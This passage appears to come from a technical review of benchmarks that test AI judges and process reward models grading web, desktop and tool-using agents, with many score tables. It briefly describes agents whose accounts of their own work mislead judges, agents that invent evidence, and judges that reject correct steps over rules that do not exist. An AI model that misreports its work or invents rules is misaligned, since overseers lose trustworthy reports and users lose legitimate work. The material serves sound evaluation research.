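| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under rule-based evaluation, but nine points lower when experts judged the attempts. As a judge, GPT-4o overstated every agent's success rate but ranked the agents in the same order as the experts did. It overstated its own success rate by less than Qwen2.5-VL's, so these results show no sign that it favoured its own attempts.

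Rule-based evaluators also reject valid successes on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the desktop-task benchmark OSWorld. Its developers had already corrected some evaluators after users reported errors. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 361 of the tasks, and the evaluators passed 55.9% of the attempts. The team checked every pass by hand and found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the roughly 160 failures. One found 37 valid successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Counting those 34 raises the agent's success rate to about 65%.

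In one of these cases, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with a shell command instead of using the menus. In another, it correctly identified a photo of Mount Hua but named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted names. A third task was ambiguous about where to add a column to a spreadsheet, and the script checked only column C.

Such errors also make good judges look less accurate than they are. Cui and colleagues built a judge that can run commands and open applications to check the result of an attempt. Its accuracy on these attempts was 83.1% against the scripts and 92.9% against the corrected labels.

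In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a lower error rate. They reviewed 150 attempts that scripts had marked as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from AgentRewardBench. Sixteen (10.7%) were valid successes, eight of them from OSWorld-Verified. Another seven involved impossible tasks, such as reading the battery level on a machine that reported no battery. But the team found no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena attempts. Without screenshots, one language model that helped with the review identified eight valid successes instead of 14, and another identified six instead of 10.

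### Newer judges on the same trajectories

The original judges use models from 2024 and early 2025. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports AgentRewardBench scores for several newer models. The table lists these scores and adds GPT-4o's earlier result.

| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 82.0 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
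| World-State-Model | Specially trained, 7B | 71.2 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| SeekJudge | Specially trained, 9B | 74.2 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Single prompt (2025) | GPT-4o | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |

SeekJudge turns the trajectory into a text timeline, then queries screenshots one at a time before giving a verdict. Wan and colleagues designed it this way because they found that adding screenshots to a single prompt made a judge worse at reading the decisive one.

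All four newer judges exceeded 70% precision, but they accepted fewer of the real successes. WebJudge and CUAJudge rejected about half of them, more than the rule-based evaluators did. Wan and colleagues emphasise that SeekJudge's F1 is 9.5 points above the rule-based evaluators', but it is only 0.7 points above GPT-4o's. Its clearer advantage is that it achieves this score with a small open model that is cheap to run.

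More elaborate judging methods don't reliably improve accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares judges on 931 attempts by phone agents. A simple judge using GPT-5-mini was right 90.8% of the time, while WebJudge's three-stage method with the same model was right 87.6% of the time and used 20 times as many tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of WebJudge, trained on web trajectories, was right 76.3% of the time.

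Different success rates among the attempts being judged could explain the gap between the simple judge's precision of 88.3% and GPT-4o's 69.8% on AgentRewardBench. The simple judge's published scores imply that just over half of the phone attempts succeeded. At that success rate, GPT-4o would also have a precision of about 88% if it accepted successful and failed attempts at the same rates as on AgentRewardBench.

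### OSReward

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses new trajectories instead of those from existing benchmarks. Annotators wrote and checked about 800 tasks for websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families attempted them, taking up to 100 steps. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 1,019 attempts, of which 43% succeeded. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer in the environment, even if the answer is correct.

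The team tested 27 judges, giving each the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots. They also report results on OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 attempts, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures caught (%) | Accuracy (%) | Successes accepted, Hard (%) | Failures caught, Hard (%) | Accuracy, Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
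| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 69.4 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 31.1 |
| Always "failed" | 0 | 100 | 57 | 0 | 100 | 70 |

On the hard subset, the best judge recognised about 70% of both successes and failures. This is much better than guessing, but no more accurate than always answering "failed", because 70% of the attempts were failures. Part of the drop comes from the team choosing attempts that had misled people and raising the share of failures, which penalises lenient judges.

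Most of the judges were lenient. Across all of them, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes three to one, and two thirds of all errors came from accepting an incomplete task, such as the one with the cereal left in the cart. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more balanced. GPT-5-mini accepted 93.8% of the successes in the full set, but 53.6% when CUAJudge used it on AgentRewardBench. CUAJudge's low recall may therefore be due more to its method or to the labelling standard than to GPT-5-mini being strict in general.

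Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing only the reasoning still lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The agents' accounts therefore helped the judges on average, although they sometimes misled them.

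Combining judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three gained about one point over the best single judge. Training a judge worked better. The team first trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a 9-billion-parameter judge, on attempts where several strong judges agreed on the verdict, then used reinforcement learning on failures that look like successes. It caught 57.6% of the failures in the hard subset, compared with 14.1% before training. Judging the full benchmark costs about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8.

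### From verdicts on attempts to verdicts on steps

Wan and colleagues tested both abilities on the same trajectories. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, has 278 computer tasks, with human labels for the outcome and for each of 5,634 steps. Only about 500 of the steps are wrong, so a judge that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 16% for detecting wrong steps.

SeekJudge's 9-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 74.2% on outcomes but only 38.0% on wrong steps. It missed two thirds of the wrong steps, and more than half of its flags were false alarms. OS-Themis, another judge, had an F1 of 59.8% on outcomes and 15.5% on wrong steps, no better than flagging every step. But OS-Themis wasn't designed to judge steps, so Wan and colleagues had to supply a step prompt. Outcome and step F1 scores also have different baselines, because successful attempts are more common than wrong steps.

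These imperfect step verdicts may still be useful in training. In one experiment, adding SeekJudge's step scores to its graded outcome score raised a presentation-editing agent's success rate on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. But a simple success-or-failure reward from SeekJudge gave 35.9%, and repeated runs typically vary by about two points, so the benefit of the step scores is uncertain.

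## ToolPRMBench and WebRewardBench: choosing the better next action

Many of an agent's actions are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, which makes them hard to label one at a time. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button. WebRewardBench and ToolPRMBench avoid this problem by having the judge compare two or more candidates for the next action. The judge sees the task and everything the agent has done so far, and has to prefer the correct candidate.

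Developers use judges in much the same way when an agent's actions are hard to undo. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd* that an agent can't book a non-refundable flight eight times and then let a judge pick the best attempt.

Comparing candidate actions is easier than judging an agent in actual use in one respect, because one of the candidates is always correct. An agent's actual candidates may all be wrong, and a judge that only ranks them can't indicate this. Comparing single actions also misses mistakes that show up later. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) therefore compares whole trajectories, because a check on the tool call alone can miss a fluent final answer that contradicts what the tool returned.

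### WebRewardBench

Kim and colleagues took 776 steps from 220 web tasks, with 707 steps from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. They treated the human demonstrator's action at each step as the correct one. Three models (GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL) supplied four wrong actions for each step. An action that differs from the demonstrator's can be just as good. For example, a model might type a product name straight into a search box instead of clicking the box first. The team removed such cases with rules and then by hand.

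Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the judge ranks the correct action first out of five, so guessing gives 20%. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the judge ranks the correct action first at every step, and guessing achieves this less than 1% of the time on a three-step task. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct action's rank, and guessing gives about 46%.

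Web-Shepherd, the PRM that Kim and colleagues trained for web agents, scores each candidate action against a checklist of subgoals. It estimates the probability that each subgoal is complete or in progress, counts "in progress" as half, and averages the results. The figures below pool published results for judges that read the page as text.

| Judge | Step accuracy (%) | Trajectory accuracy (%) |
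|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no checklist | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 32 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with checklist | 39 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini, with checklist | 41 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, with checklist | 51 | 10 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B, with checklist | 85 | 61 |
| Guessing | 20 | Under 1 |

Kim and colleagues highlight Web-Shepherd's trajectory accuracy of 85% on WebArena, against 5% for GPT-4o mini. These percentages imply only 20 tasks, of which Web-Shepherd got 17 right and GPT-4o mini got one. GPT-4o mini also had no checklist in that comparison, and it got three tasks right when given a checklist. Web-Shepherd's lead is still very large on the full set.

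Without a checklist, GPT-4o mini did worse than guessing, which would score between about 17% and 23% on 776 steps. One likely reason is that GPT-4o mini also produced some of the wrong actions, and a model is likely to rate highly an action it would take itself. Tied ratings could also have lowered its score, depending on how the team ranked them.

Web-Shepherd did much worse on WebPRMBench, a newer test that Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used in *WebArbiter*. The *WebArbiter* release lists 1,150 page states and 4,600 pairs of actions. On three of WebPRMBench's four groups of tasks, Web-Shepherd-8B preferred the correct action in an average of 59.6% of pairs, and in only 54.6% on the office software of WorkArena. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, along with 82.6% for GPT-5. In their tests, Qwen3-8B, the general model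 from which Web-Shepherd-8B was built, scored 76.7% without any training as a judge.

Peng and colleagues examined the training pairs behind the WebArbiter judges and found that only 24% contained two actions of the same type that both referred to something on the page. In the rest, the wrong action might name a button that didn't exist, or type text where the correct action was a click. A judge can learn to reject such actions without working out what the task requires. Raising the share of closely matched pairs to 75%, with almost the same amount of training data, improved a small judge's average on WebPRMBench from 74.2% to 80.7%.

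### How ToolPRMBench makes its pairs

ToolPRMBench extends the comparison format from web pages to software tools. Li and colleagues built it from four existing benchmarks for tool-using agents.

| Source | What agents do in it | Pairs | Pairs in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Carry out general tasks with a set of tools | 118 | 118 |
| ToolTalk | Use tools during a conversation | 86 | 86 |
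| BFCL | Call functions from a wide range of software interfaces | 354 | 111 |
| ToolSandbox | Use tools that change a stored state while talking to a user | 429 | 130 |
| **All** | | 987 | 445 |

Each pair comes with the user's instruction, the earlier actions and their results, and descriptions of the available tools. The judge scores a point if it prefers the correct action, so guessing gives 50%.

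Li and colleagues obtained the wrong actions in two ways. In "offline" sampling, they take a known correct run of the task, show a model the history up to a chosen step, and have it propose the next action. If the proposal uses a different tool or different key arguments from the correct action, the two form a pair. The proposed action never runs, and the history for the next step comes from the correct run, so each pair isolates a single deviation from a correct path.

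For BFCL and ToolSandbox, the team used "online" sampling, in which an agent attempts the whole task and the team keeps only the runs that fail. A language model compares each failed run with a reference solution or a list of required milestones, finds the first wrong action and writes a corrected one. The wrong action and its correction form the pair. These errors are more realistic because the agent made them on its own and they led to a failed task.

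Both methods cut the history off before the first known mistake. Li and colleagues say online sampling captures failures that develop over several steps, but the judge sees only where such a failure starts. ToolPRMBench therefore doesn't test whether a judge can help an agent recover after a mistake. In online pairs, the correct and wrong actions also come from different writers, so style differences could help or mislead a judge.

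### Working through the file-copy example

In the backup-folder task described at the start, which comes from BFCL, a judge has to choose the better of two candidate actions. One calls the copy tool, `cp`, with full file paths, and the other calls `cd` to change the current folder.

The first candidate appears to make more progress because it names the right files and the right destination, while the second copies nothing. To prefer `cd`, the judge has to notice the limit on `cp` in the tool's description, work out the agent's current folder from the earlier actions, and see that changing folder makes the copy possible.

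Li and colleagues observe that errors of this kind come from breaking a tool's constraints rather than misunderstanding the user. A judge that has learned to look for bad algebra will find no error in either candidate, since neither contains anything like a false equation, and one that rewards steps resembling the user's request will choose the wrong candidate.

### The near-chance averages

Li and colleagues tested 14 judges that they had not trained. The average weights the four subsets equally. Scores in bold fall outside the range that would contain at least 95% of scores from random guessing, given the sizes of the test sets.

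| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | **91.5** | **93.0** | 45.9 | **70.0** | **75.1** |
| GPT-5 | **87.3** | **82.5** | 44.1 | **83.7** | **74.4** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | **90.1** | **86.7** | 40.8 | **75.3** | **73.2** |
| Qwen3-14B | **74.6** | **80.1** | **35.2** | **62.1** | **63.0** |
| Qwen3-8B | **66.1** | **68.6** | **35.2** | 45.0 | 53.7 |
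| Qwen3-4B | **63.5** | **66.2** | **30.1** | **37.8** | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.8 | 50.0 | **36.7** | **38.1** | **43.9** |
| Llama-3-70B | **65.3** | **70.1** | 43.2 | **36.0** | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | **39.7** | **44.8** |
| Llama-3-3B | 40.7 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 50.7 | **43.4** |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 52.0 | **64.0** | **37.5** | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Llemma-7b-prm | 41.5 | **64.1** | 45.0 | **60.8** | 52.8 |
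| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | **33.6** | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | **29.7** | **69.4** | **36.9** | **67.0** | 50.8 |
| *Range for guessing* | 40.7–59.3 | 39.5–60.5 | 40.5–59.5 | 41.5–58.5 | 45.3–54.7 |

Li and colleagues use the last three judges to represent training on mathematics. These judges average 50.8% to 52.8%, which random guessing could easily produce. The three commercial models average 73% to 75%, though GPT-5 and a Claude 4.5 Haiku model also helped to filter the pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that PRMs trained for mathematics or web navigation do not transfer directly to tool use. A judge they trained on tool calls averaged 78.6%.

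On BFCL, 12 of the 14 judges scored below 47%, possibly because of a fault in the labels. Without that subset, the gap between the commercial models and the rest would be wider. On the other three subsets, the commercial models average about 84%, compared with 50% for Math-Shepherd and 55% for the other two mathematical models.

### Which Qwen model it was

The near-chance result is less reliable for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because it may not be a PRM. Li and colleagues list it among the general PRMs, but that is the name of a language model that solves maths problems. They cite the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes models for solving problems and a reward model that gives one score to a whole solution. The step-level judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, came out later. Zhang and colleagues made it by training the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter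 solver on step labels.

The model's name and citation both suggest that it is the solver, but the heading in the results table suggests that it is the PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is a strong judge of mathematics, scoring 73.5 on ProcessBench, so if it is the model in the table, its skill at finding mathematical errors was of little use on tool calls. If the table reports the solver instead, the result is not evidence about PRMs.

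The other two are certainly PRMs, but Math-Shepherd is weak even in mathematics, scoring 31.5 on ProcessBench and 47.0 on PRMBench. Its failure on tool calls therefore doesn't show that a good mathematical judge would fail too.

It is also unclear how the PRMs made their choices. The evaluation prompt asks which of two actions is correct, but a PRM that outputs only scores can't reply to a prompt. The natural solution is to score each action separately and choose the one with the higher score, but Li and colleagues don't describe this step. Math-Shepherd was trained to score lines of worked mathematics, so its results could depend on how the tool calls were presented to it.

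### What the averages hide

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not choose at random, even though its average was 50.8%. It was right on 29.7% of the GTA pairs (35 of 118), and a guesser would get a score at least that far from 50% about once in 100,000 attempts. It also scored below chance on BFCL (36.9%), but well above chance on ToolTalk (69.4%) and ToolSandbox (67.0%), and these deviations happen to cancel out in the average.

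The other two PRMs show the same pattern more weakly. Llemma-7b-prm scores above the guessing range on two subsets, and Math-Shepherd scores below it on ToolTalk. Of the 12 subset scores for the three mathematical models, seven fall outside their guessing ranges, compared with fewer than one expected from guessing. The true ranges are somewhat wider because several pairs can come from the same task. But even if GTA had only half as many independent pairs, the 29.7% score would be about three standard errors below 50%.

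A judge that reliably scores below chance is responding to something in the actions that accompanies the wrong action more often than the right one. Reversing all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's choices would raise its GTA score to 70.3% but lower its ToolTalk score to 30.6%. This isn't usable in practice, because a developer with a new set of tools wouldn't know whether reversing the choices would help or hurt.

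Reward models for chat have a similar weakness, and its cause is better understood. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 of them on answers that differ subtly in content and in style. Even state-of-the-art models averaged only 46.6% when the style worked against them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the wrong answer in these hard pairs is longer or more heavily formatted. A judge that favours length therefore scores worse on these pairs and better on pairs where the correct answer is longer.

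Something similar could explain the swings on ToolPRMBench. A judge that favours longer commands, or tool calls over plain replies to the user, would do well on a subset where the correct actions tend to have that feature and badly on one where the wrong actions do. Scoring a rule that always picks the longer action could help test this, but Li and colleagues report no such baseline. A habit of choosing the first action can't be the cause if the order is random. Bad labels are also an unlikely cause on GTA, where all three commercial models agree with at least 87% of the labels.

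The models trained on mathematics don't share this feature, whatever it is. Math-Shepherd scores 59.3% on GTA and 33.6% on ToolTalk, the opposite pattern from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If training on mathematics produced one particular bias, both models should fail on the same subsets.

### Controls that complicate the story

Judges with no special mathematical training also scored close to 50%. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, averaged 49.4%, and Web-Shepherd-8B, trained on web pages, averaged 49.2%. Qwen3-8B, the closest in size to the 7-billion-parameter mathematical models, scored 53.7%, but the difference between its score and theirs is small enough that it could be due to chance. The two smallest Llama models and Qwen3-1.7B did worse than any of the mathematical models.

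The scores rise with model size, from 43.9% to 63.0% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and from 43.4% to 53.6% in the Llama family. Comparing tool calls plausibly takes a good deal of general ability, which small models lack whatever their training. If so, the low scores of the mathematical PRMs show that their training didn't make up for this lack, but not that it did any harm. A fairer test would compare a mathematical PRM with the same model before its training on step labels, but ToolPRMBench's published results include no such pair.

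Qwen3-4B beat chance on GTA and ToolTalk but fell well below it on BFCL and ToolSandbox, the two subsets with errors from complete runs. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-70B also did better on GTA and ToolTalk. For these general models, single deviations seem to have been easier to judge than errors from failed runs, although the subsets also differ in their tools and tasks.

Small models can compare actions in other settings. On WebPRMBench, Peng and colleagues report 73.9% for the same Qwen3-4B and 80.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both more than 20 points above their ToolPRMBench averages. GPT-5's scores on the two tests are much closer, at 82.6% and 74.4%. A score near 50% on ToolPRMBench therefore depends on its pairs and labels as well as the judge, and doesn't mean the model can't compare actions.

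### Whether bad judges make agents worse

Li and colleagues tested whether judges with higher accuracy on the pairs are more helpful to an agent. They had different judges guide an agent in best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL. Accuracy correlated strongly with the agent's gains on both benchmarks. Judges that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a judge.

A judge that chooses at random should leave an agent's average performance unchanged. A judge that favours wrong actions selects worse ones than random choice would, and sampling more actions gives it more chances to find a wrong one that it scores highly. A judge with 30% accuracy is therefore worse to use than one with 50%.

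Kim and colleagues found the same effect on the web. They had each judge choose among five candidate actions at every step of the 165 tasks in WebArena-lite. An agent based on GPT-4o mini completed 39 tasks without a judge. It completed only 26 when GPT-4o mini judged its actions without a checklist, the setting in which that judge did worse than guessing on WebRewardBench. With a checklist, the same judge raised the total to 40, and Web-Shepherd-8B raised it to 57.

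Accuracy on pairs doesn't always predict the gain. Peng and colleagues compared Web-Shepherd-8B with a newer judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on WebArbiter's pairs. The newer judge was right on 84.5% of the WebPRMBench pairs, and Web-Shepherd on 59.6%. Yet the GPT-4o mini agent had an average success rate of 32.9% with the newer judge and 34.3% with Web-Shepherd, and the GPT-4o agent had 38.2% and 40.7%. Differences this small could be luck with so few tasks, but one would expect a 25-point lead in choosing between actions to give the newer judge a clear advantage. The Web-Shepherd figures come from earlier work, so differences in the search setup may have contributed. Another possible reason is that the wrong actions in a test set differ from those an agent proposes during a search.

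## AgentProcessBench: grading every action of a tool-using agent

AgentProcessBench has a judge grade every action in a finished trajectory instead of choosing between candidate actions. It contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps. A step is one message from the agent, usually a tool call or a reply to the user.

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four existing benchmarks and had five agents attempt each task: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. Two experts labelled each trajectory and could consult labels suggested by three language models. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. The label shares below are approximate because they come from rounded published averages.

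| Source | What agents do in it | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Average steps | Steps labelled +1 / 0 / −1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles | 64 | 3.6 | 53 / 7 / 40 |
| GAIA | Research harder questions with web search, a browser and local files | 33 | 6.5 | 38 / 9 / 52 |
| BFCL | Call software functions over several turns | 41 | 10.4 | 77 / 4 / 19 |
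| τ²-Bench | Serve a simulated customer while following a set policy | 50 | 14.2 | 66 / 4 / 30 |
| **All** | | 47 | 8.5 | 63 / 5 / 32 |

The outcome of an attempt is a poor guide to whether its steps are correct. In failed BFCL attempts, 64% of the steps were correct, and in successful HotpotQA attempts, 14% were wrong. The share of correct steps is also a poor guide to an agent's ability. The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make further mistakes.

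### Why agents need a neutral label

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, as when the agent calls the right tool or fixes an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, as when the agent opens a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, as when the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence or breaks the policy.

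A mathematics problem normally states everything the solver needs, so a judge can check each step against the problem and the earlier steps. An agent often can't know what a page contains or what a tool accepts until it tries, so a search that finds nothing may have been the best action available. Labelling that search −1 would penalise necessary exploration, but +1 would reward an agent for searching indefinitely. PRM800K also has a neutral label, but it covers ambiguous steps rather than exploration.

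The same action can get different labels at different times. For example, a tool call that fails for an external reason usually gets 0, but repeating it unchanged usually gets −1.

Judges see the whole trajectory, including what happened after each step, but are prompted to use only the information the agent had at the time. This conflicts with another rule in the prompt, which allows a false statement to get 0 instead of −1 if nothing later relies on it. A judge can check that only by reading the later steps.

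### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Under the benchmark's error-propagation rule, later steps that depend on an earlier mistake also get −1. In this invented example, a customer wants to cancel her order for a blue lamp and find out when the shop opens on Saturday. The blue lamp is order 114, and a red one is order 141.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the customer's orders | +1 | Finds the information it needs |
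| 2 | Opens the cancellation policy, but the page times out | 0 | Reasonable attempt, no progress |
| 3 | States that the blue lamp is order 141 | −1 | Misreads the list |
| 4 | Checks whether order 141 can still be cancelled | −1 | Depends on step 3 |
| 5 | Looks up Saturday's opening time | +1 | Unrelated to the mistake |
| 6 | Rereads the list and corrects the number to 114 | +1 | Fixes the mistake |
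| 7 | Cancels order 114 | +1 | Completes the request |

Fan and colleagues give step 4 a score of −1 so that an agent gets no credit for competently pursuing the wrong goal. The step is a valid tool call, and a judge that considered it in isolation might give it +1.

Other benchmarks would treat this trajectory differently. ProcessBench's format would require only the location of the first error, step 3. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an evaluation that turns ProcessBench's labels into step labels by counting every step after the first error as wrong, which here would penalise the agent for correcting itself. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines the critical step as the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error, so this trajectory would have no critical step.

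*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also judges later steps by whether they depend on the error, but its rule is narrower. A later step is wrong if it treats the earlier error as a fact and uses it to advance the reasoning, but correct if it only restates the error. Step 4 would therefore still be wrong, but it would have been correct if the agent had only repeated the order number. Dependent errors also keep the type of the original error. If a model reports a bark that isn't in the recording and later picks an answer because of it, both steps count as errors about which sounds are present.

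AudioProcessBench applies this rule to 3,872 chains of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds, with 23,497 labelled steps. About 41% of the steps are wrong, and the first error tends to come around the second or third step, when models are still describing what they hear. The best of 11 critic models, Gemini-3-Flash, had a PRMScore of 74.8 for finding all the errors, compared with 44.2 for random guessing. Several of the stronger critics judged their own reasoning less accurately than other models' reasoning, possibly because a model that makes a mistake is prone to overlook it.

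It is harder to tell which steps depend on which when an agent tries several approaches to the same problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, therefore represent each trajectory as a graph before labelling its steps +1, 0 or −1. In one example, an agent uses two speech recognition tools and an online search for the video to try to identify a place from a recording. Each approach forms its own branch, which makes it easier to see whether a failure in one affects the others.

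### How the two scores work

Step accuracy is the share of steps that the judge labels the same way as the experts. It pools the steps from every trajectory, so a 16-step trajectory counts four times as much as a 4-step one.

First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge's first −1 falls on the same step as the experts'. A trajectory also counts as correct if neither the judge nor the experts gave any step −1. In the lamp example, a judge that flagged step 4 but not step 3 would label six of the seven steps correctly but get no credit for the first error.

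Fan and colleagues tested 20 general models as critics. The table shows results for eight of them, in percent. The bottom row is calculated from the published statistics.

| Judge | HotpotQA steps | GAIA steps | BFCL steps | τ²-Bench steps | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 76.7 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 55.0 |
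| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.7 | 45.9 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| *Always +1 (approximate)* | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 | 20–47 |

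### What always answering +1 would score

The bottom row combines the numbers of failed and successful attempts with their average lengths and shares of correct steps. BFCL, for example, has 148 failed attempts averaging 9.6 steps, 64.3% of them correct, and 102 successful attempts averaging 11.5 steps, 91.8% of them correct:

(148 × 9.6 × 0.643 + 102 × 11.5 × 0.918) / (148 × 9.6 + 102 × 11.5) ≈ 77%

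The unweighted average of the four subsets is about 58%, but the published overall score pools all the steps, so the comparable baseline is 63%.

Eight of the 20 judges scored below 63% overall, including Llama-3.3-70B. On BFCL, 17 of the 20 scored below the baseline of always answering +1, including every version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may still be useful on BFCL, since the baseline finds no errors. But more than three quarters of the steps in this subset are correct, so step accuracy can't show whether GPT-5.2's flags are worth having. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem in CUAStepBench by reporting F1 on the wrong steps.

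On GAIA, −1 is the most common label, and a judge that always chose it would score about 52%. Ten of the 11 open Qwen and Llama models scored lower, and the other, Qwen3-30B with thinking, scored 53.1%.

First-error accuracy also has a substantial baseline, because a judge that never flags anything gets credit for every error-free trajectory. Fan and colleagues don't report how many trajectories are error-free, but their other statistics limit the possible range. The 161 successful HotpotQA attempts average about 0.4 wrong steps each, so at least 62% of them have none. Always answering +1 would therefore score at least 40% on the HotpotQA subset. Across the whole benchmark, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 20%, and the maximum is about 47% if every failed attempt contains a wrong step.

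Ten of the 11 open models have first-error scores between 37.5% and 46.0%, so they may be no better than this blind judge. The commercial models and Kimi-K2.5 score clearly higher, at 55% or more.

### What judges get wrong

Fan and colleagues looked more closely at the mistakes made by Gemini-3-Flash and by Qwen3-30B with thinking. Both gave +1 too often, and Qwen3-30B did so more, which was the main reason it was less accurate. Judges tended to miss repeated failed actions where the agent hadn't changed its approach, as well as small factual errors in long texts. Some also made the opposite mistake and rejected correct steps for breaking rules that didn't exist.

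Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and both judges often marked them +1. Fan and colleagues say this is because a step's value often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses a fact it found. But only about 5% of steps are neutral, so mislabelling all of them would lower a judge's step accuracy by only about five points, much less than confusing wrong steps with correct ones does.

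Thinking before answering usually helped judges, especially in finding the first error. On BFCL, it raised Gemini-3-Flash's first-error accuracy from 40.8% to 64.0%, although its step accuracy rose by only about four points. But GPT-5.2-Chat did better than the thinking version of GPT-5.2 on both scores. Long trajectories were harder for every judge that Fan and colleagues examined. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each subset, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points and step accuracy by 4 to 13. As on ProcessBench, some of the drop in first-error accuracy comes from the length itself.

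Judges that were better at predicting whether an attempt succeeded were also better at labelling its steps, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 models. Part of this correlation could come from judges inferring the step labels from the outcome. A judge that labelled every step +1 in a successful attempt and −1 in a failed one would have a step accuracy of about 65% overall. On HotpotQA, where attempts are short, it would reach about 73%, which is higher than 17 of the 20 models scored.

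The benchmark is also somewhat useful as training data. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of the trajectories, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. If those 200 have a similar mix of labels to the full set, the judge could have gained the first seven or eight percentage points just by answering +1 more often.

### No results for math-trained PRMs

None of the 20 judges is a math-trained PRM, so the results don't show how well such PRMs grade an agent's actions. Testing one would require converting its single score for each step into one of three labels, for example with two thresholds.

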